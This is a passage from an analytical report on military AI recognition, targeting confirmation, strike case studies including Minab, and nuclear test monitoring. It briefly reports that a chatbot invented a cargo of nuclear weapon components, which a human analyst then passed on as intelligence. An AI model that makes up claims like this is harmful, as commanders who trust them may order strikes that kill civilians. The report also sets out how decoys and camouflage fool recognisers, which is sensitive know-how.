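Weather can also hide parts of a familiar object. Van Woerden and colleagues covered their vehicle photographs with increasing amounts of artificial rain, snow and solid bars. The model that started at 81% accuracy lost 22 percentage points when bars hid about 80% of the picture, but 60 points when rain hid the same share. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, such as a turret or a set of wheels, while rain and snow break up every piece. Because the effects were artificial, the results are a better guide to which conditions are difficult than to how well a model would do in a real storm.

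The experiment also showed that retraining can greatly improve a model's accuracy on clear photographs with little gain in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues took a model with 55.6% accuracy on clear photographs and trained its final layer on 16 examples of each vehicle, which raised its accuracy to 88%. Its robustness, measured as average accuracy over all levels of snow divided by accuracy on clear photographs, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying each robustness figure by the matching clear-photograph accuracy gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after it.

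A model's explanations can make errors caused by bad weather sound convincing. Ranasinghe and colleagues gave GPT-4o an image of a tank in heavy simulated rain, and it identified the tank as a boat, citing "the curved hull and the surrounding water". A reviewer who knew the picture showed a desert would reject this at once, but one who had only the cropped image might find it reasonable.

### Too few pixels

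A T-72's hull is about 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it covers roughly 23 by 12 pixels. With one-metre pixels, it covers about 7 by 4, which may be enough to see that a vehicle is present but not to tell what kind it is. Enlarging the image to the 224 by 224 pixels that a recogniser takes as input adds no detail.

Ranasinghe and colleagues measured the effect of distance using photographs of eight types of vehicle, taken from 1 to 5 kilometres away. With its best prompt, GPT-4o got 74% right at 1 kilometre, 73% at 2 kilometres and 36% at 3 to 5 kilometres. Doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels on the target to a quarter, yet accuracy hardly fell between 1 and 2 kilometres before halving at 3 to 5 kilometres. A test at close range would not have revealed this drop. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may stay accurate at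 longer distances, but no model can recover details that the camera did not record.

People face the same limit, though they can sometimes compensate with information from outside the picture, such as the fact that the vehicle arrived in a convoy of fuel tankers. A model can also use this information if someone supplies it, but a recogniser that works on a small cropped image does not receive most of the scene.

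### Rare, altered and imitation equipment

Military equipment appears in public images less often than cats or cars, and Pierson writes that security classification rules often keep developers from the imagery they need to retrain a model as an opponent adapts. Labelling images is also expensive. According to The Wire China, NGA has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Armies also change their equipment during a war. Crews add armour, cages or camouflage, so a T-72 in the field may look quite different from the T-72s in the training data. A recogniser trained on parade photographs may no longer find the features it relies on. Pierson warns that a model trained on a fixed dataset can quickly become obsolete for this reason.

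Camouflage mainly causes misses by making an object look like its surroundings, whereas a decoy causes false alarms because it is a harmless object made to look like a target. Recognition software is vulnerable to good decoys because it identifies objects by their appearance. It cannot report a decoy unless "decoy" is one of its labels. Even then, it must be trained on pictures of decoys, and opponents will try to build ones that nobody has photographed.

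The landmine experiment showed by accident that software can recognise an imitation more easily than the object it imitates. The researchers tested their software on an inert mine and on 3D-printed replicas painted to match. It scored 75% to 80% on the replicas and 60% to 70% on the inert mine. The paint may not have matched perfectly, or a letter cut into the inert mine to mark it as a training device may have interfered with recognition.

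Decoys fool both people and software, and neither has a clear advantage when judging a single photograph. Adding a second sensor often helps more than interpreting the first image better. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but give off no engine heat and leave none of the tracks a heavy vehicle should make when turning. People are good at devising such checks, and software can run them across hundreds of sites once someone has specified them.

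### Telling a T-72 from a T-90

The T-90 was developed from the T-72, and the two tanks have similar hulls. Many of the visible differences, such as the arrangement of armour blocks, are on the turret and measure well under a metre. In an image at 30 centimetres per pixel, such a difference may occupy one or two pixels, and a shadow or camouflage net can hide it.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such distinctions. Van Woerden and colleagues included both the T-72 and the T-90 among their 18 types. If all the types were equally common, a model that called every T-90 a T-72 but recognised everything else perfectly would still score 94%. Their best model scored 88.5%, so it could have been good or terrible at telling these two tanks apart. To judge that, a buyer needs a confusion matrix, which shows how often each type was mistaken for each of the others.

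More labelled examples can train a recogniser to detect small differences between vehicles, provided that the image shows them. In good photographs, software may eventually do this better than most analysts because it can compare a turret with thousands of others, including rare variants that an analyst might forget. Poor images often support only a broader identification, such as "a tank of the T-72 family". Many recognisers cannot give this answer because their designers supplied only specific models as labels. Adding broader labels, and using them when the software's calibrated score for a specific model is low, would reduce confident errors but lose some detail.

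### How analysts make mistakes

If the 84% figure is right, the Army's analysts misidentified or missed about one object in six. The figure does not show whether their accuracy changed over a shift. The closest evidence is the drone experiment by Wohleber et al., in which students using unreliable software got worse at telling similar tanks apart after about 45 minutes. Telling similar vehicles apart is therefore a poor task to leave until the end of a long watch.

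Expectation also causes errors, because people interpret unclear shapes according to what they have been told. An analyst looking for a car bomb may see one in an ordinary car loaded with containers. Kraus recounts that a US drone strike, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. A US Air Force inquiry found that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, had contributed. One Maven team member later argued that the civilians would have lived if the military had adopted its software sooner, but this is speculation. The software might have labelled a white car correctly, but the mistake was about what the car was being used for.

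This weakness is hard to train away because context helps analysts as often as it misleads them. Knowing that a brigade equipped with T-90s is in the area is a good reason to lean towards "T-90" when the image is blurred. Relying on that knowledge becomes dangerous when the analyst then reports the tank as new evidence that the brigade is there.

Analysts also disagree with one another. The Missouri reviewers, for example, accepted different numbers of real missile sites from the same list. Maven had the same problem when volunteers from the armed services labelled its training images. According to The Wire China, their work was too poor and inconsistent to use, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. Commercial labellers later did the job with varying success.

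Inconsistent labels also affect the software, because it learns from them, and they distort its test results. If 10% of the answers in a test are wrong, a perfect recogniser would score only 90%, while one that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score higher. Having two experts label each image separately and then settle their differences would give a better answer key, but at more than twice the cost.

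Professional experience does not automatically carry over to new kinds of deception. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) asked intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They got 72% right, when guessing would have given 50%. In earlier work, members of the public scored about 75% on the larger pool from which the images came. Training raised the analysts' accuracy to about 82%, though the true improvement could be anywhere from 3 to 15 percentage points. They mainly became better at recognising real photographs as real. This matters for identification because an analyst who dismisses a genuine picture of a launcher as fake misses the launcher.

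### What each side does better

Software has the advantage when the objects are common, the images are clear and the conditions match its training. One example is sorting 50,000 vehicles into cars, lorries and tanks. A person might label any one vehicle more accurately, but would take weeks to sort them all. Software is also good at matching a clear image against a large catalogue, so it can suggest an obscure variant that an analyst has never seen.

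People have an advantage over software when the object is damaged, altered or absent from the training data, because they can reason from a few examples or a written description. They can also say that none of the available labels fits. The evidence for this advantage is limited because most published tests measure only the software. For example, Maven's accuracy reportedly fell from 60% to 30% in snow, but no figure was given for analysts working in the same conditions. Analysts would probably lose some accuracy too, but it is hard to believe they would lose half.

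Newer vision-language models make this boundary less fixed because they can use written descriptions and context. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that asking a model to describe a vehicle before naming it usually improved the answer. In one thermal image, this corrected the answer from "tank" to "armoured personnel carrier". Measuring how much of the human advantage remains would require analysts and current models to identify objects in the same military images under the same conditions.

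People have the clearest advantage in establishing who an object belongs to or who is using it, because the image often does not contain the answer. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had overlooked, and the ground commander called in a strike. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a sharper image or better recognition software would probably not have shown who was inside.

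## Confirming a detection before anyone acts on it

Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road at Barisha. Before firing, US forces also needed to know who was in it and whether they posed a threat. Confirmation is supposed to establish such facts, and it is the last stage at which a mistake causes only a delay.

### The procedure, step by step

The US armed forces describe their procedure mainly in the manual *Joint Targeting* (Joint Publication 3-60) and in an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on no-strike lists and collateral damage. Neither presents it as a single checklist, and some of the steps overlap. Staff may have weeks to work through them for a headquarters they plan to attack on the first day of a war, but only minutes for a launcher that has just left its shed, though the same law applies in both cases.

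Positive identification comes first. The US instruction defines it as reasonable certainty that an object is a legitimate military target, which requires more than naming the object. Software can supply the name, with a confidence score and pictures of similar vehicles, but a person must rule out innocent explanations and establish who controls the object. "Reasonable certainty" has no official percentage, and a recogniser's confidence score would be a poor substitute because it only rates the labels on a list against each other.

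Staff then look for a second source, meaning evidence that did not come from the sensor or report behind the original detection. For a launcher, this could be an intercepted radio message, a radar image or an account from someone nearby. *Joint Targeting* calls this kind of work vetting, in which analysts assess the accuracy of the intelligence supporting a proposed target. Software can quickly search many databases for reports about the same coordinates, including reports that contradict each other. A person must find out where each report came from, because two may repeat the same claim.

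A record's age matters more for some objects than for others. A ten-year-old record of a bridge probably still gives the correct location, while a record of a mobile launcher can be wrong within hours. Buildings are harder, because their use can change while their position and shape stay the same. Software can flag old records and compare the latest image with earlier ones, but a person has to decide whether a new wall or gate means that somebody else has moved in. The date on a record can also mislead if it shows when someone last edited the record instead of when anyone last looked at the site.

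Next, staff check the target against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. A computer is very good at this because it only has to compare coordinates. People have to keep the list complete and get it to whoever is firing. In October 2015, a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, found that the crew had taken off without the list. A missing entry is just as dangerous, because a search of the list gives the same result for an unregistered school as for a barracks.

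Planners also estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. They work out how far the weapon's effects reach, identify the buildings within that distance and estimate how many people are inside from the building's type and the time of day. Software does the geometry in seconds and can count people in a video. But neither software nor an analyst can count people under a roof, so the estimate depends on what the planners believe the building is for. If the record wrongly lists a school as a barracks, the planners will assume that soldiers are inside. A person can sometimes discover the mistake by watching who comes and goes over several days.

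A military lawyer then advises whether the attack would comply with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may fire. The commander makes the decision. Software can assemble the file and flag a missing required image, but it cannot settle how much expected harm to civilians a military gain would justify, because harm and gain have no common unit. The lawyer usually works from the same file as everyone else, so legal review is a weak safeguard against a false statement in it.

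US doctrine divides damage assessment after a strike into physical damage, the target's loss of function and the effect on the wider enemy system. Software can compare images from before and after and measure physical damage, such as a hole in a roof. People have to establish whether the target still works, who was killed and whether it was the right target, since a missile can destroy the wrong building exactly as planned.

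### Correct identity and lawful target status

An attack can be unlawful even when the target has been correctly identified. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but uses nearly the same definition.

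Of the four properties in the first part, an image shows an object's nature best. A tank is military by nature, so recognising one does much to show that it passes the test. Use and purpose are much harder to see. A school in which soldiers have set up a command post can become a lawful target, and it normally stops being one when they leave for good. Software that labelled the building "school" both during their stay and afterwards would be right each time, but the label would not help anyone decide whether to attack.

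Correctly identifying a person or vehicle does not always establish whether an attack would be lawful. An analyst may be right that someone is an enemy soldier or that a vehicle is an army lorry, but an attack would generally be unlawful if the soldier is trying to surrender or the lorry serves as an ambulance. A pickup truck could be carrying fighters or farm workers. A higher-resolution image might reveal a rifle, but many civilians in war zones own rifles.

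The protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that an object that normally has a civilian purpose, such as a house or school, is civilian. The US Defense Department added a similar presumption to its *Law of War Manual* in 2023. Missing evidence therefore counts against an attack, but a recogniser usually has to pick the best label on its list however weak the evidence is.

Even a confirmed military target may be unlawful to attack at a particular moment. Commanders must not order a strike if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on an ammunition store beside a market could fail this test at noon but pass it at three in the morning, when the market is empty.

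### What makes a second check independent

Suppose a machine is wrong about 5% of its detections, and a reviewer checks every one. The share that is still wrong afterwards is:

machine's error rate × share of those errors that the reviewer misses

| Per 1,000 detections | Wrong before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with separate evidence | 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 (0.5%) |
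| Reviewer who sees only the same image | 50 | 1 in 2 | 25 (2.5%) |

The second reviewer leaves five times as many errors, even though both look at every detection. One reason is that the cases the software gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher because of a shadow, a person who sees only that picture may well make the same mistake.

Overall accuracy, the usual measure of a reviewer's skill, hides this problem. Suppose the reviewer who sees only the image correctly accepts all 950 of the machine's true detections and catches 25 of its 50 errors. That reviewer is right in 975 of 1,000 cases, or 97.5% of the time, but misses half the errors that the review is meant to find. A useful test would therefore report the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch.

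Adding reviewers does not necessarily remove more errors. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 images, three reviewers who each miss half of them would leave about six, provided their mistakes were unrelated. If the same 25 images fooled all three, 25 errors would remain. A single check of a different kind, such as a thermal image showing whether the engine is warm, could remove more of these shared errors than many people looking at the original picture.

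Two checks can also share a weakness when they use different images. Both may rely on the same old database record, or the second reviewer may already know the first one's answer. An agency can deal with the second problem by showing the reviewer the raw image before the machine's label. Shared records are harder to deal with because the two checks may come from different offices and look unrelated.

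A report written by a person may still depend on a machine's output. *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) describes a human-written analysis that relied on false claims from an AI model. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a US special operations analyst wrote it, and the chatbot had invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components, bound for Iran, on a Chinese-flagged ship. An officer who read the analysis as human confirmation of a machine's lead would have counted the same claim twice. Tracing the claim back to someone or something that observed the cargo is the only protection against this error.

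The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. To do that, they need evidence that doesn't come from the machine. A sceptical analyst who has only the machine's image and record can reject more recommendations, but will have little idea which ones are wrong.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport. The driver of the Corolla, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The military did not use Maven for this strike, so the case shows how confirmation can fail without it.

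US forces had intelligence that the Islamic State's local branch might use a white Corolla in another attack. They followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistook ordinary stops and the loading of containers of water for preparations for a bombing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war but blamed errors in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication.

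The car was a white Corolla, as reported, but positive identification failed because nobody had good evidence that it carried a bomb. The intelligence tip was weak as a second source because it described one of the most common cars in Kabul. If 2,000 white Corollas were on the road that day and one was a car bomb, a match with the description alone would mean a one in 2,000 chance that this was the right car. Everything else depended on how people interpreted the car's movements. They did so with the tip in mind, so the eight hours of video did not give them an independent check.

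The check for civilians failed too. Said reported that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, although an observer would have had to be looking for the child to notice. Software that counts people might have helped, because its count would not have depended on any theory about the car. But it would still have had to detect a small figure in a courtyard, and someone would have had to act on the alert within two minutes.

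The first damage assessment repeated the mistake. Central Command said that large secondary explosions indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car. It withdrew this account on 17 September, after journalists had investigated the strike. The people assessing the damage had started from the same belief as the people who ordered the attack, and they interpreted the explosion accordingly.

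Said recommended better sharing of information, a review of how strike teams check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias, such as assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusions. That person would be most useful with access to different evidence. In Kabul, a telephone call to the aid organisation could have been more useful than another hour of video, although it might have been impractical during the operation.

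### Barisha, October 2019

In the Barisha strike, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, whereas the observers in Kabul had watched one car for most of a day. Shabibi reports that most US surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. That explains why an extra detector was useful, but also suggests that few other sensors were free to check what it found.

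The known facts point to a failure of positive identification. A vehicle near a raid on the leader of the Islamic State could have been carrying reinforcements, and the ground commander had troops to protect. But three men driving home from work would have produced the same detection. If the survivor's account is right, nobody established who was in the vehicle before the helicopters fired.

This has to remain provisional, because it is not public what else the commander knew, what Maven displayed or how long the decision took. After rejecting the survivor's claim, the Pentagon opened a second review in response to an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, so earlier public discussion of the strike did not take into account that software had made the first detection.

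The case also shows a drawback of better recall. If the software had missed the vehicle, as the people did, the three men might have driven home. More detections mean more decisions about whether something is a threat, so an armed force that adds a better detector without adding ways to confirm its output can end up attacking more people by mistake. Missing a vehicle full of fighters could also have been disastrous, so the remedy is to improve confirmation rather than switch off the detector.

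### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Torpey says there were two, both Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the school and neighbouring buildings.

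There is no final death toll. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Iranian state media gave 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor gave 156 and that UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The UN count is probably the best available, since it is one of the most recent and comes from neither side in the war.

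#### What investigators have found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, has published the fullest findings. In September 2026, it concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding.

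The UN mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News. This finding helps locate the error because it rules out a stray missile and spillover from an attack on the nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission also called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use.

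The US State Department rejected the findings. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's own findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by mid-September, according to Gulf News.

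#### What unnamed officials have told the press

Everything known about what happened inside the US targeting process comes from press accounts, mostly based on unnamed officials. The accounts agree on the central point that American records still listed the site as military long after it had become a school.

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base. A satellite image from 2013 showed one compound, but three years later a fence separated the two parts and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarises reporting by CNN. Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, adds that an image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

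At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

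The UN mission gives a somewhat different basis for the attack. According to AsiaOne, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. Both accounts could be true, since a report of a commander would have seemed more plausible at a place listed as a Guard facility. But they would require different checks. An up-to-date image could have corrected the record of the building, but it could not have shown whether the Iranian commander was inside. Even if he had been there, the officer ordering the strike would have had to weigh his death against those of the children.

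#### The disputed role of AI

Nobody has publicly established how much AI contributed. According to Torpey, Bloomberg's sources said that staff entered the site and other candidates into the Maven Smart System, which returned the site as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. The officials considered this overreliance on the software one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery.

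Other accounts blame people. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that AI's role was unclear and cites officials who told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said that human analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake.

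That last claim is doubtful. Software that compared old and new images could have detected the fence in 2016, but a system whose baseline began in 2020 would have had only images of a school that looked much the same every year. It would have flagged nothing unless someone had set it to compare the image with the description in the database.

Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, was also part of Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that it suggested the school.

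A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing showed the company's software to be at fault, and that responsibility for the data and for spotting gaps in the intelligence lay elsewhere. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) cites former officials who said that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed.

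Software can perform as programmed and still contribute to an accident. *Machine Failing*, a study of military accidents involving software, criticises investigations that count only a breach of technical requirements as a failure. It argues that weak contact between developers and users leaves dangerous gaps. In one of its examples, from Saudi Arabia in 1991, a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran caused a Patriot missile battery to fail to stop a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not expect soldiers to leave the system on for so long. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's users made the reverse mistake by assuming that the software did a check it had not been built to do.

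The accounts are compatible on the present evidence. People let the record go out of date, and others may then have relied on software to detect this. Such reliance is a form of automation bias, and it can occur even when the software outputs nothing false about the building.

#### Which steps failed

The check on the record's date failed first. The entry was about ten years out of date, and CNN's sources said analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

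A second source would probably have exposed the error. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An enemy can label a command post as a school, but these listings should still have prompted someone to look at a recent image. Instead, later checks that looked separate seem to have relied on the same old database entry, so they could have failed together. The no-strike list would be little help if nobody had recorded the building as a school, and an estimate of civilian casualties would start from the assumption that it was a Guard facility.

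Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have broken this chain, since looking for schools is part of their job. Torpey reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist at any command reviewed the site before the launch. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day, which left less time for extra confirmation.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. President Trump nevertheless told reporters in March that he believed Iran had done it.

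#### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but no published figures show how many errors they catch or miss.

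The public information may be the most valuable addition, because a school's website does not depend on the military's records. Software that only compared those records with one another could find them consistent even if they were all wrong.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. When it flags an entry, a person has to investigate, decide whether the entry is wrong and, if so, correct it. The analyst had already investigated the building in 2019, but it stayed listed as a military site for almost seven more years.

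## Checking compliance with treaties and ceasefires

An inspectorate that suspects a violation has to convince governments, including allies of the suspected party, whereas the people who confirm a target before a strike have to convince their own commander. The inspectorate also normally has to give the suspected party a chance to explain. Software can do much of the searching, but other states are unlikely to accept a model's confidence score as proof of cheating.

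### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects data from more than 300 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive material. The treaty's protocol, in the text published by the CTBTO (2022), requires the organisation's data centre to use both automatic processing and human analysis. The protocol leaves the final judgement about any event to states, so the centre's analysts approve a list of events, but the CTBTO does not issue a finding that a country has tested a bomb.

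At each seismic station, software compares the strength of the latest few seconds of ground motion with a longer average and records a detection when the ratio exceeds a threshold (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). A second program, Global Association, then looks for places and times at which a single event could have caused detections at several stations. It produces three successive lists of possible events, one, four and six hours behind real time.

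Analysts start from the third list. They throw out false events, correct the arrival times and locations of real ones, and search for events the software missed. In *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, Qorbani, Wang and colleagues write that the centre aims to issue the reviewed bulletin within ten days, and will have to do so within two days once the treaty is in force.

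Between June 1999 and May 2023, the software listed 1.27 million possible events. Analysts saved 945,000 events, of which 760,000 met the stricter criteria for the reviewed bulletin. These totals overstate the software's performance because many of the saved events were never on its list. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts had added 27% of the events saved between January 2010 and November 2022, or about 36 a day. If that share held for the whole period, about 690,000 of the saved events came from the software's list, and analysts dropped about 46% of the events on it.

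Estimates of how many events analysts add depend on the method and the bulletin. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, give the lowest figure because they count only events that analysts found by scanning for ones the software had missed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and Alamneh | Events added by scanning | 17–21% |
| Wang and colleagues, by identification number | Saved events with no automatic original | 27% |
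| Wang and colleagues, by matching the two lists | Saved events with no automatic equivalent | 36% |
| Kitov | Reviewed events that did not start from the automatic list | about 40% |

Most of the added events are small, with magnitudes around 3.5, but some are larger. Wang and colleagues traced one of magnitude 4.4 near the coast of Chile. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1. Eight seismic stations detected the Chilean event, and the software put it on the first list but dropped it from the second and third. The software had mislabelled the type of wave at all but one of the stations, which probably made the detections harder to fit together, and an analyst had to rebuild the event. The network is relatively insensitive in that region, so the case does not show that the software would drop an explosion of the same magnitude elsewhere.

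#### What NET-VISA changed

NET-VISA is a newer program that learns from the analysts' past decisions. It proposes possible events and compares how probable the detections would be with and without each one. In the organisation's own comparison, covering July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, and the older program found 70%. Precision was similar, at 47% for NET-VISA and 44% for the older program, so analysts would still have to reject about half of the events NET-VISA proposes.

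In an earlier trial, two analysts examined 116 events that NET-VISA had proposed for three days of data and that were absent from the finished list. They accepted 42. Both the older software and the people who reviewed its output had missed these events, although only six were strong enough for the reviewed bulletin.

Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA mainly for a second look after finishing the standard list. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, report that the number of saved events rose by about 4.6%. This is much less than the difference in recall might suggest, probably because analysts were already finding many of the missing events by other means. Ali and Alamneh, whose data run to the end of 2024, still recommend building NET-VISA into the main automatic process.

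NET-VISA takes into account where earthquakes usually happen, so one worry is that it might miss a bomb tested where there are none. Its designers therefore gave every place on Earth some probability of an event. For North Korea's 2013 test, the location lowered the event's score by about 13 points, but the score was still more than 800. A very weak explosion would have less evidence in its favour, so the location could matter more.

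#### Why silent stations matter

Analysts reject many automatically generated events because stations that should have detected them recorded nothing. The Global Association software uses only stations with detections, so it can combine unrelated signals from distant places into one plausible event. An analyst also checks the other stations that should have recorded it. If three working stations each have a 90% chance of recording a real event, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000.

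*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could screen out false events before analysts see them. In the data used, experts had rejected more than 58% of automatically detected events. The method calculates which stations should detect an event of a given size and location, and what they should record. It then scores how well the actual detections and non-detections match these predictions, and feeds a few such scores into a simple classifier. An analyst can see whether an event failed because its arrival times were wrong or because a nearby station did not detect it. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues argue that treaty monitoring needs decisions that people can explain in physical terms.

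#### Screening out earthquakes

After the analysts finish, software sorts the reviewed events again, this time looking for signs that they were natural or at least not nuclear, such as an origin deeper than anyone could dig. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the software screens out about 32% of the events. It doesn't consider another 35% because they are below magnitude 3.5, and 19% have too little data. The remaining 14% have enough data but show no clear sign of being natural.

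The software also calculates a score from the ratio of two kinds of seismic wave, but the organisation does not use it because it might screen out an explosion. States seem to prefer the fuller list, since the reviewed bulletin has 117 subscriptions and the screened version has 15.

The organisation has good reason not to use software to declare violations. North Korea's six declared tests all took place in the period covered by the 760,000 reviewed events, a rate of about one test per 127,000 events. A classifier that mistook one ordinary event in 1,000 for a nuclear test would have produced about 760 false accusations. A false accusation could give the accused state's rivals an excuse to resume testing, and a missed test could let a state develop a new weapon unnoticed.

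### The accusation against China

In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify an explosion as consistent with a nuclear test, so these data alone could not establish the cause.

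Decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a cavity to muffle it, makes that limit more serious. Liang cites an estimate that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. A 400-tonne test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes.

Other experts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in images of the test site. The United States may have had better evidence, but an American official declined to say whether it had intelligence beyond the public seismic data, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

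More sensitive software found more leads but did not settle the question. Kitov searched the organisation's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 again, looking for signals that resembled those of known events in the region. The search found 30 candidate events, compared with one in the reviewed bulletin. Their timing and locations suggested that most came from mines and other industry. Analysts had not reviewed them, and many candidates of this kind turn out to be false.

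#### What an inspection would add

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but nuclear and chemical explosions of the same size produce very similar waves. Radioactive gas or particles would be much stronger evidence that the explosion was nuclear. If none reaches a monitoring station, inspectors may have to look for traces on the ground.

Under the treaty, any member could request an inspection based on data from the network, its own lawfully collected technical information or both. The suspected state would have up to 72 hours to explain. The Executive Council would decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval would need at least 30 of its 51 votes. The inspected state could comment on the draft report, and its comments would go to every member with the final version. A state that made an abusive request might have to pay for the preparations or temporarily lose the right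 to request inspections.

None of this is available yet, because the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not.

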